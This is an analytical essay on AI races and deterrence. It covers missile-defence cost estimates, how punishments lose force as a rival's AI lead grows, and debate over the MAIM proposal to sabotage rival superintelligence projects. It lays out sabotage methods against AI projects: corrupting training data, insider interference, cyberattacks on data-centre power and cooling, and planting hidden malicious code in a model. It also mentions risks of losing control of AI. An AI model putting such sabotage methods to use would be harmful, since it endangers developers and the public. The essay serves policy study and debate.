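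Defence has always cost more than attack. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker. This comparison is called the cost-exchange ratio. If AI did most of the engineering and cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000, the ratio would reverse, and the trailing country could no longer keep up by building more missiles.

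Pimpale supports the forecast with the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28–48% of their spending and administration another 21–22%, and most of that is desk work that AI might automate. Even if AI eliminated both expenses, 31–51% of the companies' present costs would remain. To make rockets ten times cheaper, AI would also have to make production three to five times cheaper. Pimpale thinks this is possible because the price of parts also includes a lot of engineering. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 though its materials cost a few thousand.

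Pimpale expects the price of a ground-based interceptor to fall from about $70 million to $3 million. Its silo, which costs about $21 million, would not get much cheaper, so builders would have to house several interceptors together. Pimpale estimates that hundreds of these missiles, each carrying tens of small interceptors, could stop 20 enemy missiles with 16 warheads each. At today's 55% success rate, it would take about 3,200 small interceptors to have a 90% chance of stopping all 320 warheads. If the enemy added nine convincing decoys for each warhead, it would take 32,000. Pimpale would use lasers to tell decoys from warheads, since a pulse that nudges a light decoy hardly moves a heavy warhead.

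Pimpale also proposes putting interceptors in orbit to hit missiles just after launch. The essay estimates that 100,000 of them would cost about $20 billion, half for the interceptors and half for launching them, if launch prices fall from about $1,600 per kilogram to $100. At today's prices, launching the interceptors would cost $160 billion, which the United States could still afford over several years.

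Only orbiting interceptors near the launch site can reach a missile in time, so Pimpale assumes that the defender needs 10,000 in orbit for every missile an enemy can fire from one place in quick succession. At the essay's low price estimates, each missile added to a submarine's salvo costs the defence another $2 billion, far more than the missile itself. The cost ratio in space still favours the side that wants to retaliate, even after AI has cut the defender's costs. Pimpale's plan therefore depends on a successful hunt for submarines and on ground-based interceptors stopping the missiles that the orbiting ones miss.

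For comparison, Winter-Levy cites a missile defense system that the US government is discussing, which might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

Even a perfect missile defence would leave other ways to deliver a nuclear weapon. Fearon suggests that a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory or release underwater drones near ports. Russia has developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, partly because it worried about American missile defences. Pimpale replies that Poseidon can threaten only coasts, and that a country able to find every submarine could find torpedoes too. Goldstein and Salib suggest that, as a last resort, a weaker state could threaten to cause a nuclear winter by detonating a hidden stockpile on its own soil. Pimpale considers a similar threat using bombs built for heavy fallout, but notes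 that most of the fallout would land near the explosion. The government would therefore have to convince its rival that it was willing to poison its own people first.

### Who adapts faster

Fearon and Pimpale reach different conclusions, but neither thinks defences could stop an intact arsenal, and both expect production to be slower than design. Fearon argues that even a brilliant weapon design needs production lines, trained crews and thousands of small decisions that people will argue over. Pimpale calls production the main technical uncertainty, because much manufacturing skill is known only to people who have done the work. Pimpale estimates that the leading state would need two to five years to turn a sufficient AI lead into the ability to disarm its rival, and separately allows three to five years for building the missile defences.

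Pimpale and Fearon disagree about what the trailing state could do in that time. Pimpale expects the leader's engineers to answer each countermeasure faster than the trailing state can produce the next one. Fearon assumes that the trailing state will usually keep up, because hiding is easier than finding, but does not estimate how long its countermeasures would take to put in place.

Some countermeasures take many years to build. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the first American Columbia-class submarine, which began construction in 2020 and should be finished in 2031. An AI lead could appear and mature within that time. Decoys, higher alert and extra warheads on existing missiles take months or a few years. The trailing state would therefore lose a race to build new classes of submarine but might win one that depended on decoys and camouflage.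 Industrial capacity matters as well as AI, so the country with better AI might not build more drones. In *Mike Horowitz Testimony* (2026), Horowitz thinks China could end up ahead in fielding new undersea systems over 10 to 15 years because it has fewer constraints on production and is more willing to deploy imperfect equipment.

The trailing state also has to notice that it needs to adapt. Winter-Levy points out that nobody can hide a huge interceptor programme, but a state that suddenly got much better at analysing the intelligence it already collects might show no outward sign. The most dangerous period may come early, when the leading state can locate more launchers than anyone realizes. Something similar happened from the 1960s to the 1980s, when Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow straits, which let the US Navy track them better than most people knew.

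*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, argues that a nuclear deterrent only gives a state time, and that the outcome depends on whether the state can use it. On this view, China could probably protect its deterrent against an American lead because it has its own AI industry. Russia has far more warheads but almost no ability to compete in AI, so it might delay its decline but not reverse it. The smaller nuclear states would be the easiest to disarm. The post treats the size of the arsenal as less important than the industry behind it, while analysts usually rank nuclear powers the opposite way. Its prediction for Russia depends on AI bringing explosive economic growth, an assumption much more speculative than its point about China.

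### Whether anyone would dare

An attacker also has to believe that its strike would succeed. Lalwani imagines telling a president that an AI system knows with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are, and asks whether the president would believe it without doubt. Winter-Levy adds that leaders know what a nuclear war looks like but have only a vague idea of what losing an AI race would mean, so they would worry more about the risk of a failed strike.

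There is some historical evidence that a state with a nuclear advantage may not attack. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. Pimpale reports that a secret American study in 1983 found, under generous assumptions, that the new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos, at a time when the navy could track almost all Soviet submarines. The United States did not attack then either. But the Soviet Union could still have launched its missiles on warning of an attack, so American leaders had good reason not to trust the study and never had the near-certainty that Pimpale describes.

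Pimpale also considers a leading state that tries to make its rival give in without attacking it. The leading state could build its satellites and interceptors in full view and let the rival conclude that resistance was hopeless. It would need less confidence in the system than it would to attack, because it would put its cities at risk only if the rival refused. The trailing government would have to decide whether to refuse, knowing that nobody had tested the system.

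Both sides would be acting on beliefs that could be wrong. Karl Mueller, in the same collection as Fearon, warns that a state might attack early if it wrongly thought it was about to lose its deterrent. It would probably take less drastic steps first. Pimpale expects that, before anyone finishes a megaproject, governments will enlarge their arsenals, shorten decision times and rely more on launch on warning. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) reports that the United States, China and Russia are already upgrading their arsenals and bringing AI into their command systems.

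Tan's model of the AGI race assumed that the state that finished second could not strike back at all. None of these assessments supports that assumption for the moment AGI arrives, and even Pimpale's is about what a leader could build over the following years.

### How a partial loss weakens the threat

A state can lose much of its power to deter without losing all its weapons. In the earlier numerical example, a threat failed when the punisher's remaining capacity fell below 74%. A nuclear threat remains effective after larger losses, then weakens quickly as the number of warheads that would arrive approaches zero.

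Specialists disagree about how much of a rival's arsenal a state must be able to destroy before that ability matters. Winter-Levy describes an academic view that destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would be pointless, because the other 10% would still devastate the United States. The American government has long held that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, and that the ability to limit damage makes its own threats more believable. If the government's view is right, an AI lead would help a state long before that state could disarm a rival.

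The trailing state's will to punish would weaken too, since a government with only six usable warheads would probably hold them back unless its survival were already at stake. In a comment on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a reader suggested that retaliation might also hurt less, since AI systems destroyed in a war could be restored from backups. The post's author agreed that this could make leaders more willing to take risks once they no longer needed their citizens' work.

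Nuclear deterrence also depends on what a government is willing to punish with nuclear weapons. Goldstein and Salib observe that the American arsenal didn't stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the stakes for Americans were not high enough to risk a nuclear reply. They conclude that if nuclear deterrence survives, the loser of the AI race could still defend its own territory but could no longer fight effectively for distant interests, so its rival could win proxy wars and seize lesser prizes. The forum post describes a patient leader that would never make a demand large enough to provoke a nuclear war, though it concedes that nobody can predict how large that would be.

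Fearon and Winter-Levy would answer that a country with a far larger economy has trouble coercing even a small nuclear state. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output, yet they have not made it give up its nuclear weapons. This is good evidence that a nuclear state can refuse demands, but much weaker evidence that it can punish a rival for getting ahead, which North Korea has never managed to do.

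### Cyberattack, conventional strikes and supply cut-offs

The milder punishments depend more directly on keeping up technologically. An AI that is good at finding flaws in an enemy's software can also find flaws in its owner's software. Fearon thinks the net effect is unclear if both sides have similar AI, but that a side with a large lead might remove every foreign intrusion from its own systems while disabling its rival's systems. Securing its own systems would still take time, because thousands of companies and public agencies would have to install the repairs.

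Pimpale expects cyberattacks on a well-defended AI project to delay it by several months at most, even with several methods combined, plus any time the project loses to added security. The methods include corrupting training data, altering settings and attacking the software inside chips. In 2024 an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance apparently sabotaged colleagues' AI training for months while attending meetings about how to fix the problems. A state could do more, though most of what the intern did relied on weak security.

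Pimpale concludes that sabotage works only early, because once the lead is large the capable AIs already exist. A trained model is a file of a few terabytes that its owner can copy to other sites, so destroying data centres after training would not remove it. But the owner needs enormous numbers of chips to run enough copies to design and build a new arsenal, and losing data centres would slow that work. Sabotage therefore probably remains useful for somewhat longer than Pimpale suggests.

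Conventional missiles could do that damage, at the risk of starting a war. Fearon expects AI to make such missiles much more accurate and the trailing state's launchers easier to find, though that state could protect its launchers as it would nuclear forces, by moving, hiding and multiplying them. The rival could also defend against conventional strikes more easily than nuclear ones. If one nuclear warhead in 20 gets through, it destroys a city, but a large data centre site could survive one conventional warhead in 20. Interceptors that let through too many warheads to protect a country from nuclear attack might therefore be good enough to protect its AI industry.

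Supply cut-offs may stop working as a punishment before either side has much of an AI lead. The United States and its partners can restrict China's access to advanced chips because one Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print them. China could cut off most of the American supply by attacking Taiwan, where the chips for Nvidia and Google are made. Pimpale expects both countries to have complete supply chains at home by about 2030, which could remove this means of punishment.

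Cutting off materials could become a better weapon than cutting off chips. Pimpale argues that when AI makes intellectual work cheap, physical resources account for more of what an economy needs. A leader that wanted to build 100,000 interceptors would need metals, and a trailing China could withhold rare earths. Withholding them later would therefore do more harm than withholding them today, at least until the leader opened its own mines. But Winter-Levy calls the record of coercing nuclear-armed states with sanctions and cyber operations "extremely mixed", so even a painful cut-off might not make the leader give anything up.

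### How long each punishment would last

The table combines these assessments into five stages of a rival's lead. The sources don't divide the process this way.

| Stage of the rival's lead | Nuclear retaliation | Cyberattack | Conventional strikes | Supply cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small lead | Intact | Can delay AI projects by months | Can destroy data centres | Strong while chips come from abroad |
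| Large lead in software, few new weapons | Probably intact, unless hidden intelligence gains expose launchers | Fading as the rival repairs its systems | Slow the rival but can't remove its models | Chips matter less, materials more |
| Rival building sensors and interceptors, for roughly 3–5 years | Strong enough to deter invasion; decoys and dispersal help most now | Brief disruption | Fading around defended sites | Can slow construction if materials are scarce |
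| Sensors and interceptors in service | Uncertain; perhaps a few warheads | Very little | Very little | Little, unless many countries take part |
| Decisive strategic advantage | At most, last-resort weapons set off at home | None that would matter | None that would matter | None that would matter |

If AI improved very suddenly, the second stage might last only weeks. The third stage would shorten less, because it takes time to build factories and launch satellites. A trailing state with strong AI could stay in the third stage indefinitely, while a state with none would probably move through it at its rival's pace.

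The punishments a government would be most willing to use are also the first to lose their effect. It might answer a rival's AI breakthrough with a cyberattack or a trade embargo, but within a few years these might do little harm. Its nuclear weapons would probably still work, but few leaders would start a nuclear war because another country had finished building an AI.

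## Proposals for deterring a bid for superintelligence

Most punishments would lose their force once a rival had built a superintelligence, so the best-known proposal is to threaten the project while it is unfinished. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) proposed this and named it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI.

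### How MAIM is meant to work

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state would have two fears if a rival were about to become the only one with a superintelligence. The rival might keep control of the AI and use it to dominate everyone else, or it might lose control of the AI and endanger everyone, itself included. Because both outcomes threaten other states, they would rather sabotage the project than wait. A state that expects this sabotage has less reason to try to build a superintelligence. The argument is partly a prediction that states will behave this way whether or not anyone plans for it, and partly a recommendation that they make the standoff more orderly.

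The saboteur has a ladder of options, from spying to war.

| Step | What the attacker does | What the target loses |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Steals information about the project | Secrecy, and possibly the model itself |
| Covert sabotage | Uses insiders or hackers to corrupt the training of a model | Work, without knowing why |
| Overt cyberattack | Disables data centres' cooling systems or power supply | Computing time and some equipment |
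| Strikes on data centres | Destroys them with missiles or drones | Buildings and chips |
| Wider hostilities | Attacks or threatens targets unrelated to AI | Whatever the attacker chooses |

Everything up to strikes on data centres is meant to make the project fail, which is deterrence by denial. Wider hostilities would hurt the rival even if the project succeeded, which is deterrence by punishment. According to MIRI, starting with milder methods gives the target a chance to back down and lets an unsure attacker find out whether they are enough.

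The main red line is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research and development, in which each generation of AI systems could be better at designing the next. The proposal would still allow companies to use AI to help their researchers, as they do today. Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion is the most plausible way for a state to turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody could close. Hendrycks gives the example of thousands of AIs doing fully automated research. This would probably take months to produce a superintelligence, and a rival could notice and disrupt it.

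To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to tell each other how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and develop inspections that can distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre serving ordinary customers. They also want states to avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals take it as preparation for a breakout. Under MAIM, a government would therefore have to leave its most valuable technology partly open to attack.

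### Acting before the rival succeeds

Several critics compared MAIM with nuclear deterrence and found it much weaker. Hendrycks and Khoja replied in September 2025 that MAIM works differently. They argue that a state disrupts a rival's project as soon as it sees the project as an imminent threat, so it doesn't need to survive an attack before it acts. It also doesn't have to admit to the sabotage, because a government whose training runs keep failing has less reason to pay for more of them. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this strategy to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force.

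Sabotage mostly solves the problem of losing the means to punish, because the saboteur acts while its own forces are intact and it can still prevent the loss. But the comparison with Iran is less encouraging than it looked in September 2025, since the bombing there delayed the nuclear program only briefly. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China both have them.

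A threat to act before the rival succeeds depends on other conditions, which can be checked against MIRI's seven conditions for deterrence. Under these, the threatening state must have the means and the will to punish, and the threatened loss must outweigh the rival's gain. The state must also be able to monitor its red line and explain it clearly. The rival must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing that line, and its leaders must respond to incentives.

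### Whether anyone would see the line being crossed

MIRI thinks the red line comes too late. The AI that a company uses to write software, which MAIM allows, is much the same AI that could take over its research, so a rival could move from permitted to forbidden use with very little warning. Companies also can't predict exactly what a new model will be able to do, and they often improve it after training by giving it better tools. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge all this from a distance.

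Jason Ross Arnold gives the fullest account of the difficulty of monitoring a rival's progress in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Spies can count chips and data centres, but these may be a poor guide to progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model built with far less computing power than American companies were using, and American policymakers said they were surprised. Progress may also come in bursts too quick for intelligence agencies to follow. A rival would have to watch at least a dozen American laboratories working on the most advanced models, some of them spread over several sites. A state that steals a laboratory's secrets to check on its progress could also use them to catch up.

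Even good monitoring would produce many false alarms. Suppose a state watches 20 large foreign projects, one of which is attempting a recursion. Its analysts recognize the dangerous one 90% of the time and wrongly flag 10% of the harmless ones. They can expect 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so about one alarm in three is real. If they demand stronger evidence, they might wrongly flag only 1% of the harmless projects but miss the dangerous one half the time. Nearly three alarms in four would then be real.

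Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous but attribute it to the race itself, since rivals would misjudge each other with or without MAIM. They also cite projections that a recursion would need months or years to reach superintelligence, leaving time to respond. If that were too little time, they argue, states could use inspections to agree on earlier red lines. The first point is fair, but a wrong estimate will do more harm if the state making it has promised to sabotage rivals based on its estimates.

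It is unclear how governments would get the inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand them. MIRI points out that this is circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. A state could avoid this problem by threatening targets with no clear link to dangerous AI, but that comes close to blackmail, which states have good reason to resist.

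MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. Satellites can see large buildings, and very few companies can make the chips. But the line would also forbid a great deal of useful AI. It would be harder to enforce with military force too, since a government would have to attack a factory over a danger still years away.

### Progress in small steps

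Even a state with perfect intelligence about a rival would have to decide when to act, and there may never be an obvious moment. In September 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the AI model Claude, estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). Claude worked under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to estimate how much of the work Claude had led. If the share rose steadily, it went up by about four points a month, and a foreign government would have had no more reason to attack in June than in May.

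How close the line seems depends on the measure. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code in May 2026 but could not yet design its own successor. A government that looked at the share of code written by AI would have thought the line was close, while one that looked at who decided which problems were worth working on would have thought it was some way off.

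The effect on the speed of research may be far from smooth, though. Suppose AI does a share $s$ of the work in no time at all and people do the rest as fast as before. Research then goes at most

$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

times as fast. At 26% the limit is about 1.35 times the old speed, and at 50% it is double. At 90% it is ten times and at 99% a hundred. Real research doesn't divide this neatly, but the pattern gives some support to Hendrycks and colleagues, because automating the last tenth could matter more than everything before it. It also supports MIRI's worry about warning time. A rival could watch the share climb for a year while very little seemed to change, and then have only a short time to respond.

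Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have hinted that they might answer a very destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds the example of Russian aircraft near NATO's borders. Nobody has said exactly what a Russian drone must do before a NATO country shoots it down, but Russia would probably send more drones if it knew that none would ever be shot down. Maass's model of salami tactics also gives MAIM some support, because a state is more willing to resist a small loss when it fears that much larger ones will follow, and a government that believed in superintelligence would fear very large losses.

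Hendrycks and Khoja say that if words fail, the first acts of sabotage will show the rival that it has crossed a line. This is in tension with their claim that nobody needs to know who the saboteur is. A company whose training run fails for no apparent reason may blame a bug and start again. The sabotage has to be recognizable to work as a warning, and then the rival knows whom to retaliate against.

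### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Critics also doubt that the attacks would do enough damage. MIRI notes that developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could restore the last good copy. A computer worm built to destroy equipment might do little better. Stuxnet, which damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges in the late 2000s, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips are spread across many buildings under different operators, who could switch off the power to stop the damage spreading. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a company can rebuild its data centres, train elsewhere or move underground.

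RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr raised a blunter objection in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. As Mazarr restates it, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that AI is unusually easy to disrupt for now. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to be easily put underground, security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A company could fix these weaknesses, but doing so would slow it down, so the threat would hold the rival back even if nobody carried it out. Delaney suggests an easier method. China could plant hidden malicious code in an American model, or merely claim to have done so, and American commanders might then be afraid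 to use the model for anything sensitive.

This evidence suggests that sabotage could slow an AI project but probably not stop one for good. That agrees with Pimpale's estimate of a delay of several months from cyberattacks, and with the simulated races in which both projects continued more slowly.

### Why a delay may not deter

Whether a delay would deter a rival depends on how much the rival expects to lose by waiting. Suppose a superintelligence is worth 100 to a government today, and the government values a benefit 5% less for every year it has to wait. A three-year delay reduces that value to about 86, so an attempt that requires resources worth 2 is still well worth making. MIRI concludes that delay alone is unlikely to stop a government that badly wants a chance at lasting dominance.

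A delay matters more to the leading state if a rival could use it to finish first. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and its rival's sabotage delays it by eight. The rival would then finish two months earlier. A delay longer than the lead therefore works like denial, but only for a rival with a strong AI project of its own. Russia could slow an American project without coming any closer to finishing first, which may be why Hendrycks and Khoja think states with weak AI programmes might turn to outright war if they lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leader's models. The leader could also sabotage the rival in return, and if both projects were delayed by eight months, the leader would keep its six-month lead.

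Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr see a problem even if sabotage works perfectly. A government loses its project whether it gives the project up or carries on until somebody sabotages it. If that is all it can lose, it is hardly worse off for carrying on.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer by tying the threat to particular methods. A government that builds AI without a recursion keeps what it has, and one that attempts a recursion puts all of it at risk. That difference matters a good deal. In the earlier example, where a rival stood to gain 100 and lose 2, sabotage had to work 98% of the time to deter. Now suppose the rival already has an AI industry worth 30, the recursion would raise the total to 100, and successful sabotage would destroy everything. The attempt is a bad bet whenever

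$$100(1-s) - 2 < 30$$

so the sabotage has to work only 68% of the time. This is probably the strongest argument for MAIM, though it needs attacks that wreck the whole industry, and those are high on the ladder.

If sabotaging a rival's AI projects can't impose a large enough loss, the attacker can threaten punishment beyond those projects, as the last step of the escalation ladder in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) allows. MIRI thinks MAIM would probably need this threat to outweigh the gains from superintelligence, but warns that relying on it gives up the main advantage of deterrence by denial, its lower risk of escalation.

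It also brings back the problem of timing, because an attacker that starts with milder methods takes longer to reach wider hostilities. If the attacker needs two months to notice a recursion and six weeks each to try covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks and strikes on data centres, it gets to wider hostilities after about six months. Unless the earlier attacks have slowed the project enough, the rival may have finished by then and be able to block the threatened attack or make the attacker regret it.

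Instead of escalating gradually, an attacker could begin with its most severe measures while the rival is still vulnerable, but it would then be starting a war with a nuclear-armed state over a research project.

### Whether a government would dare

The rival can also threaten the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American nuclear posture review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders planning to shut down an American data centre by attacking its power supply would have to consider this, and they might prefer the risk of American dominance to that of nuclear war.

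Hendrycks and Khoja instead cite the same American policy as evidence that vague threats can work. But if a vague threat of nuclear retaliation has kept rivals from attacking the American power grid, it might also keep them from attacking the power plants that supply American AI. If the example supports MAIM's red lines, it also supports the threats that would discourage states from enforcing them.

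Some commitments could make sabotage easier to carry out. A government can act in small steps that each show it is serious, and attacks on remote data centres would kill fewer people. A commenter defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article argued that stealing a rival's model is also a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two states. Theft kills nobody, and the target may never find out. Theft is probably the most believable threat on the ladder, and it might also be the most useful for a state with enough chips to run the stolen model.

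MIRI thinks that a rival's caution could help deter it. A fairly high chance of sabotage could deter leaders who hate losing, even if the gamble looks good on average. But staying out of the race is also a gamble if they think another state will win it. MIRI also observes that private companies build much of this technology, and a government may let them continue because it fears that interfering would ruin its chance of winning.

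### Putting a number on it

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, tried to estimate how likely MAIM is to describe the future. For simplicity, Delaney assumed that the United States leads and China is the saboteur, then reduced the argument to three premises and gave each a probability. China expects to be almost completely disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70%). If so, China attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months (60%). If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%). Multiplying the three probabilities gives 25%.

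The same figures imply three other outcomes.

| Outcome | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| China doesn't expect to be disempowered | 0.3 | 30% |
| China expects it but doesn't attack, or achieves too little | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| China's attacks work, but the United States doesn't back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |
| China's attacks work, and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |

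The outcome to which Delaney assigns 17% is the most worrying, because two nuclear powers would be fighting openly over AI and neither would be willing to stop. On Delaney's figures, four in ten of the cases in which China's attacks succeed would end that way.

Delaney treats the premises as "largely independent". If each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true, as Delaney's wording suggests, multiplying them is correct whether or not the premises are independent. If Delaney judged each premise separately, independence matters, because without it the chance that all three are true could be anywhere from 0% to 60%, given separate chances of 70%, 60% and 60%.

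Delaney recognizes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back hard. Suppose the United States would back down in 60% of cases and China can guess fairly well which ones. If China attacks in 90% of those cases and 15% of the rest, it still attacks in 60% of cases overall, but the chance of the full sequence rises from 25% to about 38%. Other connections between the steps would lower the figure. If superintelligence looks more decisive, China has more to fear and so more reason to attack, but the United States would also give up more by backing down.

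The definition of the second premise also leaves out the best result, in which the threat works without an attack. Delaney says that if American leaders expect China to attack and expect to give in, their best course may be not to race, at least visibly. The second premise would then be false, because China would not have attacked. The 25% is therefore better read as the chance that China's sabotage forces a slowdown than as the chance that fear of sabotage prevents a race.

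### The danger of acting early

A threat to sabotage an unfinished project gives the project's owner a reason to strike first. Arnold describes the reasoning: if the other side thinks we are close to finishing, it will attack, so we should attack first. Each government knows that the other can reason this way too. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr feared that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other so anxiously that a misunderstanding becomes likely. Cyberattacks make this worse, since Powell's model implies that the least destructive attacks are the most tempting.

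Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race would push states towards early attacks anyway, and that agreed escalation ladders and inspections would at least give them options short of war. They also argue that governments could treat a bid for dominance through superintelligence as an act of war and sabotage as self-defence, and they expect international norms to move in that direction. If norms did, a government would find it easier to justify attacking a real recursion, or equally a harmless project that its analysts had misread.

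In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined what might lead a state to attack over AGI and applied their analysis to three scenarios. They judged the chance of preventive war low in absolute terms, and thought a state was more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

MAIM is mainly about states attacking the leader before it succeeds, but in that second finding the leader has already succeeded and attacks those trying to catch up. One reason to expect this is that a state with AGI knows what the technology can do and may have better weapons because of it, while a state that fears a rival's AGI has to act on a guess. Trailing states have another reason not to rely on punishing the winner later, since the winner may attack before they can build up their strength.

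Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* uses the same fears to argue against racing at all. People who want the United States to race usually believe that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put their own survival first. If they are right, China would also see an American superintelligence as a mortal threat and would have strong reason to attack before it was finished. If superintelligence would not be decisive, the United States would gain much less by racing. Katzke and Futerman add that a country that hurried to win might lose control of its AI, or that its government might become powerful enough to escape democratic limits.

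Their argument is strongest against an open race by a state whose rivals can hurt it. A government could accept both premises and race anyway if it thought it could finish in secret, or that its rivals would not grasp the danger in time. Delaney thinks China might not grasp it in time, because more influential figures in China than in America doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence.

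### Relying less on threats

Mazarr's proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, would have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each country would also invest in intelligence about the other, avoid falling decisively behind in AI, and protect its society against AI-enabled attacks and accidents. Mazarr regards MAIM as the reverse of what kept the peace in the Cold War, when neither side could strike first without suffering retaliation.

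Under this plan, states would protect AI partly by hiding, spreading out and hardening data centres, which MAIM asks them to limit. If the United States followed Mazarr's advice while China believed in MAIM, Chinese planners could see American data centres going underground and conclude that a breakout was near. The two proposals also rest on different forecasts. Mazarr expects progress to be slow and uneven enough for both sides to keep up. If a recursion could open a huge lead within months, a promise not to attack would protect whichever side started one.

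The AGI Rideout strategy, which Frelinger and Mueller proposed for the United States in April 2026, has a similar purpose. It would use resilience and new countermeasures to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. MAIM responds to the weakness of late punishment by acting sooner, whereas AGI Rideout tries to ensure that a state could still defend itself and retaliate later. It needs no red line or judgement about when a rival has become dangerous. Its success depends on the countermeasures keeping pace with the leader's weapons, which Fearon expects and Pimpale doubts.

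In July 2026 researchers at RAND argued that countries might even gain from losing the race to advanced AI if they were better at absorbing shocks. In their middling scenarios, a modest advantage in resilience could let the loser pull ahead in the longer competition afterwards, particularly if accidents with AI spread through supply chains and infrastructure. A state that believed this would be less tempted to attack a leader. But the argument assumes that the competition continues, and a rival with a decisive strategic advantage could end it.

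The leading state could also reduce the danger by convincing others that it will not use its lead against them. But like the punisher, it has a commitment problem, because nobody could make it keep its promise after it had won.

Political scientists have studied how states make such promises believable. Kai Quek, in "Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms" (2021), distinguishes four ways of attaching a cost to a signal. Applied to a state that leads in AI, they hold up very differently once it has won:

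- **Tying hands** means accepting a penalty for breaking one's word, for instance by signing a treaty. A state with a decisive advantage could ignore most of the penalties.
- **Sunk costs** are costs a state pays at once and can't recover, such as scrapping some of its most advanced chips. Winning doesn't refund them, but the state might buy more chips.
- **Instalment costs** fall due over time, such as years of paying for foreign inspectors. The state could stop paying whenever it liked.
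- **Reducible costs** are costs that a state pays now and earns back only if it keeps its word. It might build data centres suited to serving customers but not to training new models, and recover the money from the customers.

Delaney mentions the stranger possibility of building the promise into the AI. The United States could have its most advanced models refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. This commitment could outlast victory, because the winner would depend on the system that enforced it. Chinese officials would need some way to check that the rule existed and that American engineers could not remove it, and Delaney doubts that the United States would agree to such a strict constraint.
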